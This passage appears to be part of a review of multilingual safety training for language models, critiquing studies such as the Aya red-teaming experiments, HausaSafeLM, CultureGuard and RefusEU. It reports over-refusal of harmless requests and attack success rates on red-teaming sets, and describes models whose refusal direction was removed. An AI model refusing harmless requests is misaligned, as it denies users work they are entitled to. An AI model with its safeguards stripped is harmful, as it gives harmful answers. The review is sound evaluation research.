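| Safety data only | −64.4 | −68.2 | 64.8 | 75.0 |

For every 100 harmful answers from the base model, the DPO model trained only on general data gave about 61, and the one trained with 15% safety data gave about 45. Most of the reduction therefore came without any safety data. The base model had not been optimised for safety, so large improvements were easy, and the general data presumably passed on some caution from the models that generated its answers.

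The table may understate what the safety data added, because the general mixture had 60,000 examples and the 15% mixture had only 30,000 general ones. The effect also varied by language. With DPO, adding safety data improved the reduction from 28.6% to 54.9% in Spanish, but in Hindi the reduction fell from 45.6% to 42.7%. The fifty local and fifty global Hindi seeds, expanded by a model, seem to have made no improvement on this test until safety data made up the whole mixture.

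The win rates also call for some caution. Aakanksha and colleagues had expected training on safety data alone to damage general performance, but after DPO the model trained this way had the highest win rate. GPT-4 had picked the preferred answers for training, so the model may partly have learned a style that GPT-4 tends to pick. On a separate translation test, the untrained base model did best. The study also didn't measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and ordinary prompts can't detect it.

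Applying DPO directly to the base model, without SFT on these answers first, gave a win rate of only 48% and a rate of harmful answers 10.1 percentage points higher than DPO after SFT.

### Differences between languages

The study's results contradict the claim in its introduction of a reduction of at least 37% across languages. On the original native-written prompts, the reduction in French was only 32.1%. On the translated prompts, the smallest reduction after DPO was 42.2%, also in French. The 37% figure might come from a setting that the study doesn't otherwise discuss.

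The difference between the two test sets also varied by language. Harmful answers to Hindi prompts fell by 72.4% when native speakers had written the prompts, but by 42.7% when the prompts were translated from English. In Arabic the figures were 79.0% and 57.9%. In French the reduction was smaller on the native-written prompts, at 32.1% compared with 42.2% on the translated ones. The native-written test may have been easier in Hindi and Arabic because the training data was derived from prompts by the same group of annotators who wrote the test, but this should have helped in French too.

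The annotators typed the prompts for the native-written Hindi test in Latin letters, and Google Translate converted them to Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. The experiments therefore leave out romanised Hindi, even though the annotators had chosen it.

French is also the one language in which local harm increased. In the first version of the study, Aakanksha and colleagues report that the DPO model gave fewer harmful answers in French overall but more to the local prompts, and they call for further research. In the conference version, they dropped this remark and added a chart showing that local harm in French fell by 6.3% after training on global harms alone and by 44.6% after training on both global and local harms. The chart's average reductions for training on both are higher than those reported for the 15% mixture, so the chart may show a different mixture. The increase may therefore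 be specific to one way of training.

Some of the prompts may be part of the explanation. In one French prompt labelled local, the user asks for ideas to show the incompetence of the French police and get their funding cut. Many people would call that ordinary politics. A model that became more helpful would answer it more fully, and a judge who followed the label would count the fuller answer as more harmful. Without a second native speaker's opinion on each prompt, it's hard to separate such cases from real failures.

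### Does training on local harms protect against global ones?

In the experiment with the most surprising result, the researchers trained separate models on global harms only, local harms only, and both. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to the original prompts, with the relative reduction from the base model in brackets. All the trained models used the 15% mixture.

| | Trained on global harms | Trained on local harms | Trained on both |
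|---|---|---|---|
| Local prompts, SFT | 11.4 (−56.7) | 10.9 (−58.6) | 10.5 (−60.1) |
| Local prompts, SFT then DPO | 10.7 (−59.3) | 7.6 (−71.1) | 10.6 (−59.7) |
| Global prompts, SFT | 12.7 (−64.8) | 11.0 (−69.5) | 12.6 (−65.1) |
| Global prompts, SFT then DPO | 12.2 (−66.2) | 8.0 (−77.8) | 12.9 (−64.3) |

The reductions imply that the base model gave harmful answers to about 26% of the local prompts and 36% of the global ones (8.0 is 77.8% below 36). Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that global harms are slightly easier to reduce than local ones. But the rate of harmful answers to global prompts fell further because it started higher, and after training on both kinds of prompts it was still above the local rate (12.9% against 10.6%).

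Training on global harms alone reduced local harm by 59.3%, almost exactly as much as training on both global and local harms. This weakens the argument that a model will handle a harm badly if its training data has no examples of it, but mainly for prompts like the one about Dalits, where the threat is obvious. There is no separate result for prompts like the Badjao question.

With DPO, training on local harms alone did best, and it beat training on global harms even on global prompts. One plausible reason is that local prompts often contain global harms. Training a model to refuse to threaten Dalits also trains it to refuse threats, while exposing it to an unfamiliar target. Local prompts may also be more varied, which would help the model generalize.

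That explanation seems incomplete, though, because adding global examples undid the gain. The model trained on both kinds gave harmful answers to 12.9% of the global prompts, compared with 8.0% for the model trained on local harms alone. The three models' rates were also much closer after SFT alone. The large advantage appears only when DPO follows SFT on local data, which is one combination of training method and data, measured on two sets of prompts.

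The differences are too big to come from the choice of test prompts, since the six languages have well over a thousand local prompts and three thousand global ones. They could still come from chance in training, since a second run with the examples in a different order might give a different ranking. Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement showed that DPO can be erratic.

Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the number of safety examples might also explain why training on both kinds helped slightly with local harm, so the three training sets were probably not the same size. The same problem affects the chart in the conference version, where adding local examples to global ones improved 11 of 12 results across the six languages. This is decent evidence that the extra examples helped, but adding more global examples instead might have helped too.

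The study also trained its local-harms model on French, Hindi and Arabic examples together, so the results can't show whether training on French local harms helps a model handle Hindi ones. A better test would use equal numbers of local and global examples, repeat each training run several times, and leave out one language's local harms at a time. Until someone runs that test, the 77.8% is interesting but a poor basis for deciding what annotators should write.

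### GPT-4 missed half the harm that people found

All of these figures rely on GPT-4 as the judge. To check it, Aakanksha and colleagues had paid native speakers rate answers to a sample of 100 prompts, covering both kinds of harm, in the six languages. These are the percentages of answers that each found harmful:

| | GPT-4 | Native speakers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.8 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
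| SFT | 11.2 | 25.6 | 81.8 |
| DPO without SFT | 22.3 | 38.3 | 75.3 |
| SFT then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 | 79.7 |

The study is generous in describing this as a high level of agreement that supports its findings. Cohen's kappa works out to about 0.37 for the base model and 0.41 to 0.44 for the others, well below the 0.62 among the human annotators in RTP-LX.

The errors also go mostly one way. For the base model, GPT-4 and the native speakers disagreed on 33.2% of answers, and the native speakers found 25.9 points more harm. GPT-4 must therefore have accepted about 29.6 answers in every 100 that people found harmful, and rejected only about 3.7 that people accepted. It missed roughly half of the harm. For the final DPO model, it missed about 60%. (These are estimates, because GPT-4's rates are averages over ten random samples.)

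The main conclusion holds under the native speakers' ratings. They show SFT reducing harmful answers by 55% and SFT followed by DPO by 46%, compared with 64% and 53% by GPT-4's ratings of the samples. The ranking of the four models is also the same. But the native speakers rated almost a third of the final model's answers harmful, well above the 14.4% figure.

GPT-4 also chose the preferred answers for training, and if it was as lenient there, native speakers would probably have rejected some of them. Training on GPT-4's choices gave better safety scores than training on random choices, though GPT-4 also did that scoring. Nobody has tested training on native speakers' choices between the same answers, although 5,457 pairs would have been a manageable number for them to judge.

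The published ratings combine all six languages and both local and global harms. Aakanksha and colleagues suspect that model judges are poorly calibrated for local examples, which they could test by reporting their ratings for local and global prompts separately.

### Keeping the seeds out of the test

The seeds and the test prompts came from the same dataset, so any overlap between them could inflate the results. Aakanksha and colleagues say they held the test prompts out of the training data, but they mention this only briefly, when discussing the human ratings.

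Removing the 600 seeds from the test would not fully separate it from the training data. An annotator who wrote many prompts from a list of nine categories could easily have written two nearly identical ones, and one might have become a seed while the other stayed in the test. If an English seed had also remained in the translated test, the model could have trained on the seed's English variants and then been tested on its Hindi translation.

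Neuwinger and colleagues used a stricter rule for the training part of MSafeTemp. They assigned 2,000 original prompts to training and 500 to testing, and kept every translation, paraphrase and localised version in the same set as its original. Splitting the Aya data in a similar way and searching it for near-duplicates would show whether leakage inflated the results. Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the model trained without any safety data had already improved by about 40%.

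### What followed

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha and colleagues reused the pipeline to train one model for safety and another for general ability, then merged the two models' parameters. With DPO, the best-balanced merging method reduced harmful answers by 57.8% and had a win rate of 78%, compared with 54.7% and 71% for mixing the data. Merging increased the reduction in Hindi from 42.7% to 61.1% but decreased it in English from 68.8% to 56.1%.

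They also trained a separate model for each of the six languages and merged them, which reduced harmful answers by up to 6.6% more than training one model on all the languages. Merging could suit a project where local teams train their own models. But the follow-up tested safety only on translated English prompts, so it doesn't show whether merging preserves what a model has learned about local harms in Hindi or Arabic.

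Other researchers have mainly used the dataset as a test. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) and *AprielGuard* (2025) include it among their benchmarks for guard models, and PyRIT, a red-teaming toolkit, can load the global or local prompts separately. The global/local label is now part of standard tooling, so people who rely on it inherit any mistakes the annotators made in applying it.

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of language models, reports that the guard model Llama Guard 3 marked 40–60% of the prompts in the Aya dataset and a second red-teaming dataset as safe. A manual review found that the guard model had missed some harmful prompts. Some prompts may also be fairly mild, like the one about police funding, and a guard model that checks only the prompt can't take into account what a bad answer would contain.

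The prompts are no longer hard for many models. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the rates of harmful answers were 2.1% or less. An automatic judge scored those answers, and if it misses as much as GPT-4 did, the true rates are higher. Still, a test on which every model scores below 3% does little to distinguish them. Aakanksha and colleagues had warned that a fixed dataset can't keep up with changing harms.

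Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a newer community project, tries to solve this with a pipeline that generates harmful prompts from recent news, mixing English with Hindi or Romanian. Its seven categories include cybercrime, fraud and information manipulation, which the original nine left out. Native and near-native speakers validate the prompts instead of writing them. The project can therefore quickly update the harms it covers, but a question like the one about the Badjao would probably be included only if the Badjao were in the news.

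## Training experiments with translated, corrected and synthetic data

The Aya experiments varied how much safety data a model received, but not who wrote it. Other teams have trained models on translated, corrected or localised examples, on English data alone, or on prompts without written answers. Translated data usually helps, and English data sometimes does nearly as well, at least for global harms. It is much less clear how much native speakers add, because none of these experiments isolated their contribution.

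### An early negative result

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on an English safety dataset and its machine translations. The translations covered four high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They tried SFT alone, then SFT followed by reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on translated preference pairs. For comparison, they also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. These are the percentages of harmful answers, leaving out irrelevant replies:

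| | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| SFT on translated data | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) helped about half as much in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then undid most of that gain, because the reward model picked the better answer in only 49.4% of low-resource pairs, which is about chance. SFT on a single low-resource language didn't help in any language group.

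The 45% and 20% reductions that Faruna cites come from the last row, but the drops calculated from the published rates are 42 and 23 percentage points.

Shen and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the limiting factor, since a model pretrained on little Kamba text can hardly learn to refuse in Kamba. This is plausible, but their test of it is weak. They repeated the SFT on a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining, and the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups of languages. If scarce text were the main cause of the gap, the rate should have fallen more in the low-resource languages.

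Bad translation is another possible cause, because a fairly small translation model produced the training data and translated the replies back into English for scoring. Even after SFT, only 28% of the replies in low-resource languages were relevant to the prompt, so the harmful rates cover only a minority of replies.

The result also seems to depend on the model. Tiny Aya Earth, which was built to be multilingual, later learned to give proper refusals in African languages from AfriGuard's translated and revised examples.

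### HausaSafeLM: correcting 3,000 of 10,000 examples

The October 2026 study of HausaSafeLM comes closest to testing what human correction adds. Lemofouet and colleagues started from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset in which each prompt has two answers. They dropped four types of harm as irrelevant to Hausa speakers: copyright, privacy, white-collar crime and animal abuse. Omitting privacy is debatable, since people in Kano also have private photos on their phones.

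Google Translate translated 10,000 examples, and human editors corrected 3,000 of them in four passes. The editors first fixed the grammar and idiom, then the meaning, which included restoring harmful intent that the translation had softened in the rejected answers. They then corrected the level of formality, and finally replaced Western organisations and scenarios.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on either the 3,000 corrected examples or all 10,000, and then applied DPO to each version. With the untrained model, this made five configurations. Gemini judged their replies to 500 harmful prompts and to 200 harmless ones that native speakers had written for the main Aya dataset. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives full credit for high-quality Hausa and half credit for medium quality:

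| | Harmful prompts: judged safe | Harmless prompts: over-refusal | Harmless prompts: helpfulness | Harmful prompts: language quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, corrected only | 100 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT, all data | 100 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| SFT then DPO, corrected only | 100 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT then DPO, all data | 100 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

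The first column can't show whether training made the model safer, because the untrained model already had a perfect score. The paper calls this a 100% refusal rate, but Gemini could only label responses "safe" or "unsafe", and it counted incoherent Hausa as safe. It rated 96.2% of the supposed refusals as low quality. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untrained model rambled about the shop. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the score to the model's weak Hausa rather than real safety.

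SFT taught the model to write recognisable refusals. After SFT on the corrected examples, 32% of its replies to harmful prompts were of medium or high quality, and its over-refusal rate was 40.5%. After SFT on all the data, the figures were 45% and 24.5%. This makes sense because more varied Hausa can help SFT even if some of it is clumsy.

The two SFT runs differ in size as well as in the share of corrected examples, which fell from 100% to 30%, so the comparison doesn't show that correction is a waste of effort. Even if correction is very valuable, the larger dataset could still give better results. Training on the uncorrected drafts of the same 3,000 examples would separate the two effects, and those drafts must have existed, since the editors worked from them.

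With DPO, over-refusal fell to 11%, but the quality of the Hausa collapsed, and adding the uncorrected data made almost no difference. Lemofouet and colleagues blame the DPO loss, which doesn't reward fluent Hausa. They also note that the uncorrected pairs often contrast two safe answers, which gives DPO little to learn from.

However, the DPO models score almost the same as the untrained model, and in one printed example their replies are nearly identical. DPO normally keeps a model close to its starting point, here the SFT version, so it is surprising that the DPO models behave so much like the untrained one. A mistake in loading the SFT version before DPO would produce the same pattern. If that happened, the low over-refusal rate is the untrained model's, and the experiment provides little evidence about DPO in Hausa.

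The published helpfulness and refusal rates are also inconsistent with their definitions. Gemini rated each reply to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused, with half credit for partly helpful replies. If 40.5% were refused, the other 59.5% would give a helpfulness score of at least 29.8, but the table lists 18.0. All five rows have this problem, so at least one of the two columns must contain an error or use a different definition.

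Gemini's ratings of language quality also need an independent check. One SFT model's answer described *dahu*, a food made from millet, as an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated the answer as helpful and high quality. Gemini also gave the top rating to a refusal that advised the candle thief, roughly, to avoid something good. A Hausa speaker would have noticed both mistakes immediately, but the study had no native-speaking judges. Lemofouet and colleagues recommend adding such judges in future work, along with prompts and answers originally written in African languages.

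### Localising before translating

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, used a language model to localise English text before translating it, whereas the Hausa editors localised text after translation. They localised in English because open models handle it better. Their pipeline produced 386,661 examples in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai, for training a guard model. *CultureGuard* describes a method that needs no human input and mentions only a manual evaluation of a small subset, although a review by Lemofouet and colleagues says that native speakers validated the data.

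The pipeline first picks out English examples tied to a particular culture. Mixtral-8x22B, which the team chose partly because it didn't refuse the task, rewrites them for the target region. In one case, it changed a request for jokes about Jews to one about Sardars, a term for Sikh men in India. Google Translate then translates the rewritten examples.

After the rewriting, four models classify the new text as harmful or harmless, and the pipeline keeps it only if the majority label matches the original. This removes examples that are no longer harmful, but it is a poor way to collect examples of local harms. For example, a harmless joke about an American president might become a joke about the king of Thailand. If most of the models correctly label the new joke harmful, the pipeline discards it because the label has changed. If most of them miss the harm, the joke stays in the data and the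 guard model is trained to treat it as harmless.

The team compared several versions of the guard model on eight tests. An earlier guard model with the same architecture, trained on English data, had an average F1 score of 64.2. Plain translation raised this to 81.7 and localisation to 82.8. Additional adversarial prompts and stricter filtering brought it to 84.2. Translation added more than 17 points, while localisation added about one, which could be due to random variation in training.

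The tests may understate the benefit of localisation, because sets such as MultiJail and XSafety consist of translated prompts. But localisation also added only 1.1 points (from 93.8 to 94.9) on the Aya red-teaming prompts, which native speakers wrote. Since the rewriting keeps the English dataset's list of harms, these results provide little evidence about the value of adding local harms.

### Better machine translation

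In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) translated general training data into Hindi with either Google Translate or Llama-3.1-405B. The translation was "selective" because they prompted Llama to leave code, web addresses and formulas unchanged. With 100,000 filtered Hindi examples, the model trained on Llama's translations did slightly better than the one trained on Google's, both on open-ended questions (4.15 against 3.98 out of 5) and on following instructions (46.4% against 44.7%).

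Paul and colleagues measured general ability in Hindi, not safety, and their method selects parts of a text rather than risky examples. Their experiment couldn't have shown which translator is better for safety data, because Google Translate handled the unsafe examples, about 5% of the data, in both versions. Lemofouet and colleagues incorrectly cite this work as showing that translating only high-risk safety examples makes models safer in Hindi.

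With only 20,000 Hindi training examples, the model followed 36.6% of Hindi instructions correctly. Adding 200,000 English examples raised this to 45.4%. A model can therefore learn skills from English data and use them in Hindi, which could matter for safety training.

### Self-distillation: training without written answers

If a model already refuses well in English, its own behaviour could replace written answers in other languages. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, tested this with two copies of the same model. The "teacher" receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali, together with the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The "student" receives only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

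$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the Bengali request, $x_{\text{en}}$ its English version, $c$ the instruction, $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer written so far, and $T$ the answer's length in tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two copies agree on the probability of every possible next token, and grows as their probabilities differ more. The teacher stays frozen.

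The weight $w_t$ concentrates training on tokens that the teacher is confident about and the student is unlikely to produce. Before rescaling, it is the teacher's confidence multiplied by one minus the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's preferred token. If the teacher's confidence in the refusal word "cannot" is 0.9 and the student assigns it a probability of 0.2, the weight is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. That is 16 times the weight of an ordinary word with the same teacher confidence and a student probability of 0.95, which is $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$.

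The training prompts came from XSafety in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The test was MultiJail in ten languages. These are some of the attack success rates, in per cent:

| | Llama-3-8B: Swahili | Llama-3-8B: average | Qwen-3-8B: Swahili | Qwen-3-8B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.5 | 21.2 | 94.9 | 21.7 |
| SFT | 50.8 | 8.5 | 96.2 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 53.3 | 8.4 | 94.9 | 19.5 |
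| Self-distillation on teacher's answers | 6.0 | 2.9 | 63.8 | 9.9 |
| Self-distillation on student's answers | 4.1 | 2.0 | 67.6 | 10.0 |

Llama improved in Swahili even though the training data contained no Swahili. The comparison with SFT is less fair than it looks, because SFT also cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 48.2 to 17.7, which suggests that the SFT run went badly wrong. DPO lowered the score only to 41.5, and self-distillation on the student's answers barely lowered it.

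The Qwen figures need a different caution, because Qin and colleagues count invalid replies as successful attacks. After Qwen trained on the teacher's answers, its attack success rate in Swahili was 63.8%, made up of 6.7% unsafe replies and 57.1% invalid ones. In the Hausa experiment, Gemini counted the same kind of invalid reply as safe. This difference probably explains much of why one Qwen model looks perfectly safe in Hausa while another looks almost completely unsafe in Swahili.

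Qin and colleagues estimate that generating answers costs $650 for supervised fine-tuning, $1,200 for preference training and nothing for their own method. But their method still needs the same prompt in several languages, and professional translators had corrected the prompts in XSafety twice.

Self-distillation can also transfer only what a model already does in English. If the teacher was given the Badjao question with its English translation and answered by listing reasons, the student would learn to do the same in Filipino.

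### How far English-only training carries over

Developers may not need data in other languages at all. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that DPO on English pairs alone made several multilingual models less toxic in other languages. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages whose sentences the model was better at matching with their English translations. The study covers only high- and mid-resource languages, because its toxicity scorer didn't support others, and it doesn't analyse culture-specific toxicity.

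In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe ConsistentGuard, a guard model that writes out its reasoning and learns to reason consistently across languages. It outperformed larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 examples.

The Hausa paper by Lemofouet and colleagues also describes a consistency loss by Bu and colleagues (2026), which makes a model's internal representations in different languages point in the same direction. The paper reports that this loss carried safety learned in English over to Swahili and Yoruba without any answers in those languages. This is important evidence against the need for native-written answers, though the method presumably still needs prompts in each language.

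*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of training languages. It introduces RefusEU, a dataset of preference pairs in 12 European languages. Models wrote the prompts. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the preferred answers and was told to refuse, so it didn't have to detect the harm itself. A version of the same model without safeguards wrote the harmful answers. In a manual audit of 1,200 examples, every preferred answer was a valid refusal.

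The team then applied DPO to two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These are average attack success rates in per cent, with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as the lower-resource languages:

| Training languages | Number of pairs | 8B: high-resource | 8B: lower-resource | 70B: high-resource | 70B: lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
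| No training | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English-only training removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but it worked unevenly in the larger model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts, compared with 1.5% after training on all twelve languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone isn't enough and that the balanced mixture was best for both models. Their table contradicts the second claim for the smaller model, where the average over all languages was 3.5% with the balanced mixture and 2.5% with English alone.

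The English set was also only a twelfth as large, so the larger model's problems in Slovenian might come from too few examples rather than the choice of language. A fair test would compare 2,889 English pairs with 2,889 pairs spread over the twelve languages.

Transfer may also be weaker in practice. The original Llama models had already learned to refuse in these languages before their refusal direction was removed, so the English examples may have restored an old ability rather than taught a new one. Qwen3-8B did worse in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), with an attack success rate of 23.4% on MultiJail after training on high-resource languages alone. Adding lower-resource languages gave better results.

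These experiments are fairly good evidence that developers can get much of the protection against global harms from English data. Training on MSafeTemp also helped languages that weren't in its data, and most of the improvement in the Aya experiments came without safety data. But the tests consist almost entirely of global harms, so they can't show whether English examples help a model recognise a Hausa slur.

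### What safety training costs users of each language

Safety training can also make answers to harmless questions less useful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* compares four models with copies whose refusal direction had been removed. Both versions answered harmless prompts that look harmful, and a model judge chose the more useful answer. The safety cost in language $L$ is

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{judge prefers the answer from the copy without safeguards} \mid L)$$

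A cost of 50% means that the two versions are equally useful. The averages below, in per cent, cover Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai:

| | English | Five other languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.3 | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

According to the abstract, safeguards are consistently more detrimental to people who use languages other than English, but this is true of only two of the four models. Even for those two, the judge usually preferred the version with safeguards, though its advantage was smaller outside English. Removing the refusal direction also did some general damage to Gemma, so the comparison makes its safeguards look better than they are.

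The gap for Gemma and Qwen2.5 seems real. Among answers of similar length, it shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On ordinary prompts that don't sound dangerous, it was 6.2 points for Gemma and close to zero for Qwen2.5. Part of the gap came from answers that complied but gave fewer usable details, which counting refusals would miss.

A smaller experiment in the same study tested the effect of English-only safety data by training two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, following Olmo 3's recipe, while the other received 20,000 ordinary examples in six languages. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the four other languages that the study could assess.

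English-only safety data therefore made answers less useful mainly in English, which may mean that the safeguards rarely took effect in other languages. The experiment left out Korean because both copies of the model wrote it too badly to judge.

### The comparison that is missing

The next table sets out who did what in the main training experiments:

| | Safety data | Human role in the data | Trained model | Languages | Result |
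|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Machine-translated English answers and preference pairs | None in the translations | Llama 2 7B | 10, five of them low-resource | SFT helped half as much in low-resource languages |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | Machine-translated preference pairs | Editors of 3,000 out of 10,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | Hausa | More data improved SFT; effect of correction unknown |
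| Joshi and colleagues | Localised and machine-translated examples | Check of a small subset | Llama-3.1-8B as a guard model | 9 | Translation helped greatly, localisation slightly |
| Paul and colleagues | General data, about 5% unsafe, machine-translated | None in the translations | Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B | Hindi and English | No safety result |
| Qin and colleagues | Translated prompts, no written answers | Translators had corrected the prompts | Four models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B | 4 in training, 10 in the test | Large gains, even in unseen Swahili |
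| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Model-written preference pairs | Audit of 1,200 examples | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 12 European | English alone carried over unevenly |
| *Who Pays More for Safety?* | English safety examples | None outside English | Qwen3-8B | 5 assessed | Cost fell mainly on English |

None of these studies trains one model on safety demonstrations by native speakers and another on the same number of synthetic ones, with native speakers judging the results. The experiments therefore don't show whether a developer with a limited budget should pay people to write answers, pay them to correct a machine's drafts, or do neither.

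A useful experiment would start with, say, 3,000 Hausa prompts and four sets of answers. Native speakers would write the first set, and a strong model would write the second directly in Hausa. The third would be machine translations from English, and the fourth would be the same translations corrected by native speakers. Because the prompts and the number of examples stay the same, any consistent difference between the models trained on each set would come from the answers.

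The test prompts should come from other native speakers and cover global harms, local harms and harmless requests. Judges who don't know which model they are rating would sort replies to the harmful prompts into harmful answers, refusals and non-engagement, and rate the quality of the Hausa separately.

The test also needs enough prompts to detect differences between versions. With 500 harmful prompts and a harmful-answer rate of about 20%, two independently measured rates would have to differ by roughly five percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Training each version three times would show how much the results vary between runs. Testing four versions, with three runs each, on 500 prompts would produce 6,000 replies to judge, ten times as many as in the MSafeTemp audit.

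## Collection projects: who writes the data, how they are found and what it costs

To run that experiment, or just to have safety data in Hausa, a developer would need people willing to spend days writing threats, slurs and scams in their own language. Several projects have recruited people for this work, or for less distressing work in small languages. Some asked for volunteers, while others went through partner institutions, held a contest or paid by the hour. How they recruited strongly affected who took part and what they wrote.

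### Three thousand volunteers and one Zulu speaker

The largest volunteer effort produced the main Aya dataset, which contains ordinary instructions and answers (the Aya red-teaming prompts came from paid annotators). *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered on a website built by Cohere's research lab. They could write a prompt and its answer, edit an existing pair or rate other people's work. After a year they had 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 138,844 of them new and the rest edited. Contributors approved about 81% of the new pairs they rated, compared with about 50% for xP3, an older collection.

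Contributions were very uneven, with 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. One person contributed all the Zulu pairs, and another all the Sindhi pairs. In 12 languages, five or fewer people did all the work. About 68% of registered users were men, and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35. These imbalances would matter more for safety data than for factual questions, such as the capital of Bahia, because a single Zulu speaker would be deciding what counts as harm in Zulu.

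Volunteers earned points and a place on a leaderboard. Halfway through, the organisers added a quality score and encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers became much longer. Longer answers may be good for general instructions, but the same incentive could fill a safety dataset with long-winded refusals. Points also didn't guarantee that people understood the task. Singh and colleagues found one contributor with 3,684 submissions who had used passages of text as prompts and their continuations as answers.

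Conflict, rather than motivation, caused some of the unevenness. Peppin and colleagues recount that a Burmese team of 35 volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out. The Armenian coordinator left because of another conflict, and the organisers couldn't send thank-you gifts to contributors in Somalia, Yemen and Palestine.

Cohere used the dataset to train its Aya 101 model. The volunteers' work made up about 0.1% of the 203 million training examples reported in Cohere For AI's *Accelerating multilingual AI through open science*, although the developers gave some datasets extra weight. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the Wolof data had to be left out, presumably because the underlying model didn't cover Wolof. The Wolof speakers' work therefore didn't improve the model they had volunteered to help, though it could still help another developer.

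### Forty Icelanders and GPT-4

Few language communities have had Iceland's access to American technology companies. In May 2022 the country's president led a delegation to several of them, and one meeting led OpenAI to collaborate with Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company. According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers. GPT-4 produced four answers to each prompt, and a volunteer chose the best and edited it into an ideal one. Editing allowed volunteers to provide a good answer even when all four were bad. OpenAI used the results to train GPT-4.

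OpenAI says that this method produces results with 100 examples, whereas Miðeind had been disappointed after fine-tuning GPT-3 on 300,000. A Hausa team probably wouldn't get the same results, because Icelandic is already far better represented on the web than Hausa and the Icelandic state had paid for years of work on text collections and software. Iceland has since given OpenAI over 4 billion words of good Icelandic text, according to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), published by its Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs.

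The volunteers taught GPT-4 grammar and culture, but not safety. The ministry asks developers to check that limits on dangerous output, such as bomb-making instructions, also work in small languages. It was also preparing a campaign to let the public help identify toxic and biased text, because it believes technology companies shouldn't decide alone what counts as either.

### Singapore's challenge: experts from nine countries

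In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the method in unusual detail. Partner institutes in China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam helped choose 54 participants, mostly experts in language, society or culture rather than AI.

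The organisers started with nine types of bias, based on an American benchmark. At two online workshops, participants each contributed at least ten examples, in English and their own language, and voted on which three types were most serious in their country. The Indian participants added caste, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese pointed out that age prejudice in their country tends to be directed at the young.

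The participants then met in Singapore and talked with four models, including Claude 3.5 and Aya 23. They had to behave like ordinary users and flag biased replies. For example, one participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. These are recognisably Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and each pairing matches a local stereotype. A rater who didn't recognise the ethnicity of the names would probably not have flagged the reply.

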